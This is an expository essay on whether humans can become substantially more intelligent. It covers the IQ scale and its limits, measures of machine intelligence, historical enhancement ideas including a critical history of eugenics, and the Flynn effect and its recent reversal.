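# Can Humans Become Substantially More Intelligent? Cognitive Enhancement Compared with the Improvement of Machines

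## What would count as a substantially more intelligent human?

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a healthy person's mental abilities above what they would otherwise have been. The methods in use or under discussion include schooling, drugs, training programmes, brain stimulation, the selection or editing of embryos, and implants that link the brain to a computer. People hoped to raise their mental abilities long before computers existed, but progress in artificial intelligence has added a new motive, since some technologists want people who can keep up with machines. Whether any method could achieve that depends on what "more intelligent" means and how large a gain is intended. Psychologists have measured differences in intelligence between people for more than a century, and their scale works well for ordinary differences, but poorly for extreme ones and hardly at all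 for machines.

### General ability and the IQ scale

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He named the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. According to the review *Genetics and intelligence differences*, *g* accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance (the spread between people) in a varied set of tests. The rest comes from broad abilities such as memory or spatial reasoning, skills specific to single tests, and error. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* found a similar figure, 38.9 per cent, even though its 76,783 volunteers took only four brief tests.

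Researchers still disagree about what *g* is. The usual interpretation, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains, is that *g* is a real attribute that causes people's performance across tests. Sampling theory, which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes, does not require such an attribute. It holds that any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and that this overlap alone makes the scores correlate. The dispute matters for enhancement because, if *g* is one property of the brain, a single intervention might improve performance on all kinds of tasks. On the sampling view, an intervention would have to improve a great many processes at once, or improve the few that most tasks share.

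An IQ test estimates general ability and expresses it as a position among other people. The original quotient was different. As the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) recount in *Universal Intelligence*, it divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied by 100, so that a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern testers compare people with others of the same age and fit the results to a bell-shaped normal curve with its mean at 100. One standard deviation, the usual unit of spread, is 15 points on the widely used Wechsler tests, though *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* notes that some other tests use 16. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The rarity of higher scores follows from the curve:

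| Standard deviations above the mean | IQ | About one person in | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 130 | 44 | 180 million |
| +3 | 145 | 740 | 11 million |
| +4 | 160 | 32,000 | 250,000 |
| +6 | 190 | 1 billion (10⁹) | 8 |
| +7 | 205 | 800 billion (roughly 10¹²) | 0.01 |

The lower rows are only arithmetic. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports that the norms for the newest Wechsler adult test are based on 2,020 people. A group of that size should contain two or three people above 145 and most likely nobody above 160. An IQ of 190 is therefore an extrapolation, and real abilities may not follow the curve that far out.

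IQ points also don't measure amounts of intelligence in the way that kilograms measure mass. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, Haier (2014), a psychologist who studies intelligence with brain imaging, argues that someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30 per cent smarter than someone with 100. A score of 130 places a person in the top 2 per cent but doesn't show how much more intelligent they are. The scale has no zero that corresponds to an absence of intelligence, so "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on it. Haier also denies that a rise from 100 to 103 equals a rise from 133 to 136. This is hard to reconcile with his own description of IQ as an interval scale, on which equal steps should be equal. IQ seems better described as a ranking with regular spacing imposed on it.

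With those limits in mind, "substantial enhancement" can mean a lasting gain of at least two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, in general ability. This does not include wisdom, a separate quality that a gain in IQ does not guarantee. The threshold is a convention, and nothing special happens to a mind at 30 points that does not happen at 25. But an average person who gained that much would move into the top 2 or 3 per cent of the population, a group of some 180 million people, and those around them would surely notice. Smaller gains can still matter a good deal in aggregate. If everyone gained 5 points and the curve kept its shape, the share of people above 130 on today's scale would roughly double, from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent.

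### Better scores and greater ability

We can only infer general ability from evidence such as test scores, and some tests provide better evidence than others. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of WAIS-IV in a Clinical Sample* reports a correlation of 0.96 between the scores of 298 people who took the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test twice, on average 22 days apart. That implies a standard error of 3 points (15 × √(1 − 0.96)), so about 95 per cent of scores should lie within 6 points of the person's true level. A quick test with a reliability of 0.6 would have a standard error of 9.5 points, enough to hide or mimic quite a large effect in one individual.

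Practice effects do not average out over a large group as random error does, because nearly everyone improves. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, put the average gain from retaking an identical test at 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations, or about 6 IQ points. The gain is a little over 3 points with an alternate version, while coaching produces 5 to 10. These gains stay within the narrow skills that the test exercises and do not seem to spread to general ability. *The impact of therapy for childhood acute lymphoblastic leukaemia on intelligence quotients* reports a similar pattern in a trial's comparison group, where those taking their first IQ test averaged 101, those taking their second 106, and those taking their third 109. Eight points would be a large gain from familiarity with a test, though the comparison is imperfect because the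 three groups consisted of different people.

*The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* (Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling, 2019) describes several reasons why people might score higher when they take a test again. Practice may have improved the ability itself. People may have learned tricks, such as ruling out wrong answers in a multiple-choice test without solving the problem. Or anxiety and confusion may have lowered the first score and then worn off. When the researchers gave people a pattern-reasoning test seven times, scores rose most at the second sitting, where interference from anxiety also dropped markedly. Scores kept rising until the fourth sitting, but by then anxiety no longer explained the improvement. Learning tricks makes the later score a less accurate measure of ability, while becoming calmer makes it more accurate, but neither makes a person more intelligent.

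Persuasive evidence of greater ability would therefore need a control group that takes the same tests equally often, a range of tests unlike anything the participants practised, and a follow-up long after the intervention. Haier argues that a compelling demonstration also requires a true ratio scale, perhaps one that times mental operations in milliseconds, and he concluded in 2014 that no treatment had met this standard. The standard seems right for claimed gains of 3 or 5 points but too strict for the 30-point threshold. If average adults came to outperform 97 per cent of their peers on many unfamiliar tests, and continued to do so for years, it would be odd not to call them more intelligent just because the tests lacked a ratio scale.

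### Enhancement, therapy and tools

Philosophers usually distinguish enhancement from therapy, which restores or maintains health. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI AS IA*, define human enhancement as technology that improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond the normal or gives the person a capability normal humans lack. They do not treat the distinction as strict, and they put some cases in a hybrid category, "therapeutic enhancement". For example, a paralysed patient who moves a cursor by thought has regained the ordinary ability to use a computer, but does so in a way that normal humans cannot. They also include vaccines, because immunity to a new virus is not part of the normal human condition.

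Definitions of enhancement that require exceeding the norm can exclude substantial gains. A healthy adult whose IQ rose from 85 to 100 would have gained a full standard deviation without ever exceeding the norm. Measuring from the person's own starting point avoids this problem, and it also counts gains from schooling, which few people would call a technology.

It is harder to say whether tools make a person more intelligent. A calculator gives its owner correct answers to long multiplications without improving their grasp of arithmetic. Erler and Müller reserve "enhancement" for changes in the person's own functioning and use "intellectual augmentation" for the wider class that includes help from devices. Defenders of the extended mind thesis, which the philosopher Andy Clark helped originate, would object that an external device can become part of someone's mind if it is reliably at hand,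 easy to consult, and trusted more or less automatically. Erler and Müller call the thesis controversial. Whether or not it is true, researchers can measure what a person can do unaided separately from what they can do with the device.

### Two readings of "the same body"

Making humans more intelligent while keeping their bodies human could mean two quite different things. The first is making an existing adult more able through a drug, training or an implant. The adult's brain finished most of its growth years ago, and the person can compare life before and after. The second is for parents or doctors to influence which children are born, or to alter an embryo's genes, so that new people grow up with greater ability.

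Success in one project may be little evidence that the other will succeed. A gene variant that affects how a brain develops could be useless to a forty-year-old, and a stimulant is no use to someone choosing between embryos. When parents select one embryo over another, a different child is born, but nobody becomes more intelligent. Anyone who asks "can I become smarter?" is therefore asking only about the first project, making existing people more intelligent.

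A high score alone would not make anyone a different kind of being. A person 7 standard deviations above the mean would probably be the only such person alive, but could still have a human brain that grew, tires and dies in the human way. Properties that no human body has would mark the boundary better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, lists several properties of digital systems, which can be copied exactly, memories included, moved from one computer to another, and suspended and later resumed. Someone whose thinking had moved largely onto such hardware would count as having left the human body behind, even if a body remained attached. The boundary is blurred, but a patient with a few electrodes is far from it.

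### Comparing people with machines

IQ does not work as a measure of machine intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that it ranks a person relative to a group, whereas some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the whole distribution shifts as technology advances. IQ tests include tasks such as remembering digits and doing arithmetic, which distinguish between people but are trivial for a computer. Engineers could also build a program that earns a respectable IQ by solving standard test problems but is nearly useless at everything else. In humans, a good result on pattern puzzles predicts good results on other tasks because of the correlations behind *g*, but researchers have to establish separately whether this holds for a machine.

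Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure instead. From psychologists' definitions of human intelligence they distilled one of their own: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and acts on them. An environment responds with new observations and with a reward, a number that marks success. The formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

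where $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ its "universal intelligence". The sum runs over $E$, the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. The remaining term is a weight. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each additional bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe thus counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

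Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They observe that IQ tests already rely on this principle. For example, the expected next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The measure also scores specialists sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would earn high reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else, so its total would be very low.

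The measure is much weaker as a practical instrument. No procedure can compute $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a usable test from the definition is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. The weights also depend on the computer language used to write the programs. Legg and Hutter reply that the difference between reasonable choices of language is a small constant number of bits, but ten bits change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could reverse the order of two agents with different strengths. The formula is best taken as a precise statement of what breadth of ability means, but it will not supply a score for a person or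 for any particular AI system.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has no single dimension. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, and a pocket calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly sees minds as bundles of many kinds of thinking, and he argues that no single machine will do everything better than people do, because engineering always involves trade-offs.

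Kelly is right that one number cannot describe every possible mind. Among humans, though, scores on different tests correlate positively, which makes a single summary figure informative. These correlations are also compatible with people having a variety of more specific abilities. Different kinds of mind can still be compared by breadth. If one system matches another on every task and beats it on some, it is more capable however one weights the tasks. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, define their terms along these lines. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. A program that excels in a single field does not qualify. Kelly himself reasons this way when he declines to call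 Google's search engine superhuman because people do many things better. His claim that no machine will surpass people on the full range of tasks is therefore a forecast that could prove false, and it cannot follow from the meaning of "intelligence".

His objection still applies when abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues accept that an AI system may be far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. If an enhanced person does better on some tasks and a machine does better on others, there is no fact about which is more intelligent until someone specifies the tasks and how much each counts.

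## How did earlier thinkers hope to make people wiser or more intelligent?

For most of history, people who set out to improve the human mind wanted wisdom, which they had no scale to measure. The idea of intelligence as a quantity that could be raised came only in the nineteenth century. Some thinkers relied on daily practice or schools, and others on selective breeding, unused powers of the mind, or machines. Few of these proposals came with good evidence, and selective breeding did great harm.

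### Practice and character

The Stoics, who began teaching in Athens around 300 BC, described an ideal person, the sage, who judges correctly what is good and bad and so never craves the wrong things or panics over losses that do not matter. Stoics practised for this every day, for example by rehearsing misfortunes in advance and reviewing their conduct in the evening. But strict members of the school recognised no partial wisdom. They compared everyone except the sage to drowning people, who drown whether they are near the surface or far below it. The Roman Stoic Seneca thought that a truly good man might appear once in five hundred years, like the phoenix.

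Confucius (551–479 BC) described gradual progress towards wisdom. In the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, he says that he set his heart on learning at fifteen, but that only at seventy could he follow his own desires without doing wrong. He declined to call himself a sage, though his follower Mencius insisted that anyone could become one. Later Chinese governments based their civil service examinations on the Confucian classics. The examinations selected men for their mastery of the texts, which is much easier to test than good judgement.

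Buddhists train in ethical conduct, meditation and wisdom. By wisdom they mean direct insight that everything is impermanent, that clinging to it brings suffering, and that there is no lasting self. Someone who fully attains this insight is free of craving, but many Buddhists expect this to take more than one lifetime.

None of these goals is a higher IQ. A person could lose all fear of death and still struggle with the pattern puzzles on an IQ test. The methods have lasted. Albert Ellis, one of the founders of cognitive therapy, credited the Stoics as an influence, and clinics now teach versions of Buddhist meditation. But each tradition judged its own successes, so we cannot tell how often the training produced the wisdom it aimed at.

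### Institutions and education

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who died in 1794, expected social reform to improve people's minds. In the last chapter of his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, which appeared in English as *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man* (1796), he concluded that "the perfectibility of man is indefinite".

This claim was more modest than it sounds. The historian Keith Michael Baker, who published a new translation of the chapter in the journal *Dædalus* in 2004, notes that "perfectibility" suggests absolute perfection more strongly in modern English than it did in eighteenth-century French, and he often prefers "betterment". Condorcet explained "indefinite" using the example of average lifespan. It might rise for ever while approaching a ceiling it never passes, as the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … approaches 1. Or it might eventually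 exceed any given figure, as the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does. He admitted he did not know which applied to the improvement of the species.

Most of Condorcet's argument requires no change in the brain. As facts accumulate, scholars group them under general laws and find simpler proofs, so a mind of the same power can take in more. "The energy, the real extent of the human intellect may remain the same", he wrote, while its instruments improve. He thought a young man leaving school in his day might already know more mathematics than Newton had learned or discovered. He also estimated that, even in the most enlightened countries, scarcely one in fifty people with natural talent received the instruction they needed to develop it. If he was right, universal schooling could multiply the number of trained minds by up to fifty without raising anyone's inborn ability.

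Condorcet asked only at the end whether people's natural faculties might improve. Breeders had altered domestic animals, and human parents evidently passed on their features to their children. He suggested that education might change the physical basis of intellect, and that children would then inherit the improvement. This was wrong, though it was a reasonable guess in the 1790s. A parent's schooling does not change the genes a child inherits, so each generation has to learn afresh.

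Mass schooling did arrive, and the comparison with Newton now favours students even more than it did then. But this shows only that students know more, and knowledge can grow a great deal while general ability stays the same.

The Bolshevik leader Leon Trotsky expected far more from a reorganised society. In *Literature and Revolution* (1924), he predicted that under communism the average person would "rise to the heights of an Aristotle, a Goethe, or a Marx", and that some people would rise higher still. He expected this to come partly from education. He also foresaw "artificial selection and psycho-physical training", and thought that people would gain conscious control over their breathing, digestion and instincts. He offered no evidence that any of this was possible. If Aristotle's ability was that of one person in 32,000, which probably understates it, the average would have to rise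 by 60 IQ points, twice the threshold for substantial enhancement. The Soviet Union did teach tens of millions of adults to read. But its rulers suppressed Trotsky's book, and in 1936 they banned mental testing in schools, which removed the obvious means of detecting even a small gain in ability.

### Breeding

Francis Galton wanted to raise ability by influencing who had children. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he traced the families of eminent judges, statesmen and scientists, and found that they had far more eminent relatives than chance would explain. He inferred that talent was inborn, and that a nation could become more gifted if its ablest people married early and had large families. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, from a Greek term meaning "good in birth" (UC Davis, *Echoes of Eugenics*).

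Galton's evidence could not support his conclusion. A judge's son also inherited money, schooling and introductions, and Galton had no way to separate these advantages from biology. He treated reputation as a measure of ability, although Victorian society denied most women and poor people any chance to earn one. As Merchant explains, he came to see social and racial inequality as the result of inborn differences that education could not overcome. Later studies of twins and adopted children found that genes contribute to differences in ability between individuals. Those findings do not support Galton's claim about social and racial inequality, because genes can explain differences within a group even when unequal conditions explain the gap between groups.

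Many of his successors concentrated on stopping people from having children. The American psychologist Henry Goddard believed that a single recessive gene caused "feeble-mindedness", a loose diagnosis that covered anything from severe disability to poor schooling. There is no such gene. But even if Goddard had been right, sterilisation would have worked very slowly, as the geneticist Reginald Punnett pointed out in 1917. People with one copy of a recessive gene don't have the condition, and so they go on passing the gene to their children. If people pair at random and nobody with two copies has children, the frequency of the gene after $n$ generations is

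$$q_n = \frac{q_0}{1 + n q_0}$$

where $q_0$ is its frequency at the start. Suppose that 1 per cent of people have two copies, which makes $q_0$ equal to 0.1. Another 18 per cent then carry a single copy. After 22 generations, or more than five centuries, one person in a thousand would still have the condition.

Legislators passed sterilisation laws anyway. Indiana passed the first compulsory one in 1907, and about thirty American states eventually had one. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), a case about Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had classed as feeble-minded along with her mother and baby daughter. The daughter later made her school's honour roll. Doctors in the United States sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws. German doctors sterilised about 400,000 under a Nazi law of 1933, and the regime went on to murder large numbers of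 disabled people.

Nobody has shown that eugenics raised a population's intelligence, but its ideas survived the Second World War. The American Eugenics Society kept its name until 1972, and the physicist William Shockley proposed paying people to be sterilised, with larger payments for lower IQs. This history is one reason people now object to genetic selection.

### Hidden reserves

Breeding could only affect people not yet born, but the American psychologist William James offered hope to existing adults. In *The Energies of Men* (1907), he argued that we use "only a small part of our possible mental and physical resources". His model was the second wind, in which someone who works past the usual stopping point feels worse for a while, then suddenly fresher than before. He thought that most people stop at the first layer of fatigue out of habit, but that strong excitement, an effort of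 will or an inspiring idea could carry them past it.

James's evidence consisted of striking cases. Colonel Baird-Smith, a British officer at the siege of Delhi in 1857, had scurvy, constant diarrhoea and an ankle wound that had turned his foot black. He almost lived on brandy, yet claimed that his intellect had never been clearer. He broke down as soon as the city fell. A friend of James's who suffered regular bouts of exhaustion took up Hatha yoga, with fasting, postures and breathing exercises. He collapsed after a few weeks, but tried again and recovered. James still found him a changed man fourteen months after he began. James put the recovery down to self-suggestion and saw no special value in the postures.

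Such stories suggest that people can sustain more effort than they usually do, at least for a time, but they provide little evidence about general ability. James was writing mainly about energy and will, and he conceded that his terms were vague and that there were limits ("the trees don't grow into the sky"). The preface to a book edition of *The Energies of Men* claims only that mental second wind is real and that people can find it when they need it.

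In his 1936 introduction to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, the journalist Lowell Thomas wrote that William James used to say the average person develops only ten per cent of his latent mental ability. James gives no such figure in *The Energies of Men*. As others repeated the claim, they changed ten per cent of a person's ability to ten per cent of the brain.

The claim that people use only a tenth of their brains is false. Scans show activity throughout the brain, even during sleep, and damage to almost any region impairs something. If nine tenths of the brain did nothing, most strokes would be harmless. The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which would be strange for a mostly idle organ. Only some neurons fire at any one moment, but the brain represents information through the pattern of active and silent cells. If they all fired together,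 the result would resemble a seizure.

The hope that people had untapped capacity also inspired the human potential movement of the 1960s. Its best-known centre, the Esalen Institute in California, opened in 1962 and offered encounter groups, meditation and massage. Many visitors valued the experience, but the movement's aims were more emotional and spiritual than intellectual. Haier concluded in 2014 that no treatment had convincingly raised intelligence, and this applies to the movement's methods as well.

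### Remaining human while surpassing oneself

The British biologist Julian Huxley also believed that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual potential. In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, he wrote that natural selection had produced a species able to direct its own future. He proposed the name "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity as a whole could do better, and described it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, sees this as an attempt to unite the idea that people have a core essence or potential to fulfil with the idea that they are a work in progress.

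Huxley's methods were mostly conventional. He wanted better education, more beautiful towns, and instruction in spiritual experience, which he thought people could learn much as they learn tennis. He also called for a population policy that put "quality of people" before quantity. He was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society, so the phrase probably had a eugenic meaning.

Huxley's definition requires "man remaining man", but he went on to predict an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, a fossil human whom scientists now assign to a separate species, *Homo erectus*. Beings so different would probably not meet his definition.

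Sri Aurobindo (1872–1950), an Indian philosopher and yogi, expected evolution to go beyond humans. "Man is a transitional being", he wrote. He thought the mind breaks reality into pieces and can never grasp it whole, and that even a great increase in ordinary intelligence would not overcome this limit. He believed evolution would eventually produce a "supermind" that knows truth directly, which would also transform the body. No such being has appeared. His integral yoga was meant to prepare people for the change, and in 1968 his followers founded the town of Auroville in southern India.

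Huxley's term "transhumanism" outlasted his programme. According to *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, its modern sense dates from Max More and his colleagues at the Extropy Institute, an American organisation that sought through technology what Huxley had hoped to achieve largely through education and self-development.

### Tools

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby thought it pointless to look for superior people. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) observed that testers had found few people with IQs above 150 and none above 200. He supposed that the Romans must sometimes have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but the real advance in power came with James Watt's steam engine. A modern workman could use a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of a horsepower. Ashby calculated that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, 10,000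 to one, would give its user an IQ of a million. The figure was rhetorical, since IQ is a ranking and multiplying it makes no sense.

Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from a set of possibilities. He measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If an equation has 13 symbols and each could be any of 50 signs, picking it out from all the possible strings requires 13 × log₂ 50, or about 73 bits. A child's doodling could produce the equation by accident, but it would produce wrong equations just as readily. Intelligence lies in rejecting the wrong ones, and Ashby saw that people can delegate this task. For example, someone who decides which of two plumbers to telephone makes a one-bit selection, and the secretary who then finds the number among 50,000 in the directory makes a selection of 15.6 bits.

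A machine could do the secretary's part. The user would specify the conditions a solution must meet, and the machine would try random possibilities until one met them. Ashby had already built a small example, the homeostat, from four linked electrical boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the device switched its internal settings at random among about 300,000 combinations until they did. Ashby had not worked out in advance which settings would succeed.

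Random search becomes hopeless as problems grow. A machine that tried a million strings a second would need about 300 million years to try every 73-bit string, so Ashby discussed ways to shorten the search. It is harder to ensure that the user asks for the right things. For an economic problem, Ashby suggested conditions such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. The machine would accept any society that met them, however unpleasant in other ways, so the user would still need wisdom to choose the conditions.

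The phrase "intelligence amplification" comes from Ashby's paper, but he described something closer to what we now call artificial intelligence. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* illustrates the idea with a chess program. If the designer specifies every good move, the program can be no better than the designer. A program that examines more alternatives and learns from its results can overtake the designer, whose own chess need not improve.

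In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He hoped that it would "think as no human brain has ever thought" (quoted in Inkstain's *Licklider through a glass darkly*, 2004). He based his case partly on his own working day, reporting that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think (quoted by Techopedia). If a computer took over all of that work, he would have nearly seven times as long for thinking itself (100 ÷ 15). This would be a large gain in output, but the estimate relies on one man's record of himself, and the extra time would not make any individual thought better.

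Licklider thought the partnership between people and computers might be only a stage on the way to full automation, though one long enough to be worth planning for, as Karpathy (2023) notes in *Licklider 1960*. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, produced the most complete plan for augmenting people. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he defined his goal as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He thought people's effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited". A person from a society without cars or libraries may have the same basic abilities as a city dweller, yet be unable to drive through traffic or request a book. The city dweller has what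 Engelbart called augmentation means, of which he listed four kinds: artefacts, language, methods and training. These let people break a large problem into steps small enough for a human mind to take. Engelbart therefore wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their equipment.

To speed up the work, Engelbart also proposed that researchers pursue the quickest gains first and use their increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He recommended starting with a system to help computer programmers, who could then build better tools for everyone, including themselves.

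Licklider, who had by then moved to the American defence research agency ARPA, helped fund the project. Engelbart's laboratory invented the mouse and built the oN-Line System, which let people edit text on a screen, follow links between documents, and work on a shared file from different places. Engelbart showed all this to computer specialists in December 1968, in a 90-minute session later known as the Mother of All Demos.

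Office workers now take most of these inventions for granted, but Engelbart had also hoped that people's intellectual effectiveness would improve as much as travel had since the days of horses and sailing ships. Nobody has shown that it did. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Vision for Humanity* stresses that technology was never the main focus of his research, and its *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* maintains that we have realised very little of the report's potential. The public took up his inventions much more readily than his training. The laboratory had designed the mouse to go with a keyset, a small device with five keys that the other hand pressed in combinations to type letters. *Douglas Carl Engelbart* notes that the keyset never became as popular. A beginner can use a mouse within minutes, but the keyset took practice.

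## Have schooling and better health already raised intelligence?

Average IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, enough to meet the threshold for substantial enhancement. Nobody planned the rise, which came as people went to school for longer, ate better and caught fewer serious diseases over several generations. Psychologists doubt that general ability rose as much as the scores did. If it did, humans have already become substantially more intelligent without changing their bodies. In some countries, scores have since begun to fall.

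### The rise in scores

The rise was easy to miss because publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition of a test. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, found that groups who had taken both an old edition and a new one scored higher on the old one, because its norms came from an earlier population that had done less well. If scores rise by 3 points a decade, a group that averages 100 on a new test will average about 106 on a test with norms twenty years older. In 1984 Flynn used such comparisons to show that Americans had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. He recalls in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* that later that year he received data showing enormous gains among Dutch men in a single generation. By 1987 he had found gains in 14 countries, and other writers named the rise the Flynn effect.

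Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries. These covered almost 4 million people and the years 1909 to 2013. The gains varied by type of ability:

| Type of test | Typical task | Average gain per decade (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (reasoning with little prior knowledge) | Completing a pattern | 4.1 |
| Spatial | Rotating a shape mentally | 3.0 |
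| Full-scale (a mixture of tasks) | A complete Wechsler test | 2.8 |
| Crystallised (acquired knowledge) | Defining words | 2.1 |

The pace also varied. Full-scale scores rose by 7.2 points a decade between the 1920s and 1935, by 2.1 from 1935 to 1947, by 3.0 from 1947 to 1976 and by 2.3 after 1976. Scores on tests of knowledge almost stopped rising after 1987.

Several proposed causes don't explain this record well. Television and computers may train people to handle visual puzzles, but they arrived too late to explain the gains of the 1920s. Scores also rose in rural Kenya, where few people had such devices. *IQ on the Rise* compared children in the Embu district in 1984 and 1998 and found the largest gains on Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test. Pietschnig and Voracek put these gains at about 1.8 points a year, or 25 points in 14 years. They also consider marriage between people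 from more distant communities, which might reduce harmful genetic effects, but this could account for at most 3 points in fifty years. They think schooling contributed but probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because it cannot account for the large gains on fluid tests.

### General ability or particular skills?

Taken at face value, a 30-point gain implies that half the people of 1909 would score below 70 by 2013 standards. A score of 70 is the usual boundary for intellectual disability, yet these people ran farms, railways and governments. Flynn concluded that either children had become far brighter than their parents or IQ tests were sometimes poor measures of intelligence.

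Psychologists can partly separate these possibilities by checking whether a test works in the same way for different generations, a property called measurement invariance. In the simplest model, a person's expected score on subtest $j$ is

$$E(x_j) = \tau_j + \lambda_j\, g$$

where $g$ is general ability, measured from the average of the earlier generation. The loading $\lambda_j$ shows how strongly the subtest depends on $g$, and $\tau_j$ is the expected score of someone whose $g$ is zero on this scale. The test is invariant if $\tau_j$ and $\lambda_j$ stay the same from one generation to the next. A rise of $\Delta g$ then raises each subtest by $\lambda_j \Delta g$, so the subtests with the highest loadings gain most. If one subtest gains much more than this, people with the same general ability have become better at that particular task. Perhaps they practise something similar at school,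 or guess more often when they don't know the answer.

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues checked five tests in this way and concluded that increases in the underlying abilities could not explain all the gains. Pietschnig and Voracek likewise found smaller gains on tests that depend more on *g*. Their result relies on ranking knowledge tests as the best measures of *g* and reasoning tests as the worst, an order many psychologists would reverse.

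*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who took Wechsler tests between 1957 and 1999, when they were 7 to 15 years old. Full-scale IQ rose by about 3 points a decade, but on eight of the eleven subtests the change was larger or smaller than the subtest's loading on *g* predicted. Where these discrepancies appeared between birth cohorts, they amounted to between 1 and 3 IQ points a decade. Scores tended to rise more than predicted on non-verbal subtests and less than predicted on verbal ones.

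Giangrande and colleagues nevertheless reject the view that such gains are "hollow". They argue that *g* is a statistical summary, not intelligence itself, and that the harm from iodine deficiency or a head injury does not correspond exactly to *g* either, yet nobody dismisses it. These arguments are a good reason to take the gains seriously, but they do not show that general ability rose by the same amount. The researchers' model with a single general factor yields a rise of 3.1 points a decade, but it fitted the data poorly on most measures.

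In his later work, Flynn suggested that schools and modern jobs had taught people to sort things into abstract categories and to reason about situations they had never encountered. IQ tests reward both habits. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. In Louisville, one of the largest differences between old and new test norms was on Similarities, the subtest that asks such questions. If Flynn is right, people did improve at a useful kind of thinking. It would still be a mistake to treat the whole 30-point gain as a gain in general ability, and no study has established how much of it was.

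### Falling scores

The Norwegian armed forces have tested the intelligence of nearly all young men for decades, so Norway is a good place to study the recent decline in scores. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) used the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose until the cohorts born in the mid-1970s and then fell.

Some researchers had attributed the decline to genes. If people with lower scores have more children, the average could fall over time, and immigration could also change the mix of families. But both processes change which families the next generation comes from, so neither should create a gap between brothers. Full brothers each inherit a random half of each parent's genes, so the younger one has no systematic genetic disadvantage. If younger brothers score lower than older ones by about as much as the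 whole population declined over the same interval, something must have changed in the conditions in which they grew up or took the test. The comparison has to allow for birth order, because firstborns tend to score slightly higher. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, found that differences within families reproduced the rise, the turning point and the decline, and concluded that this rules out genetic explanations.

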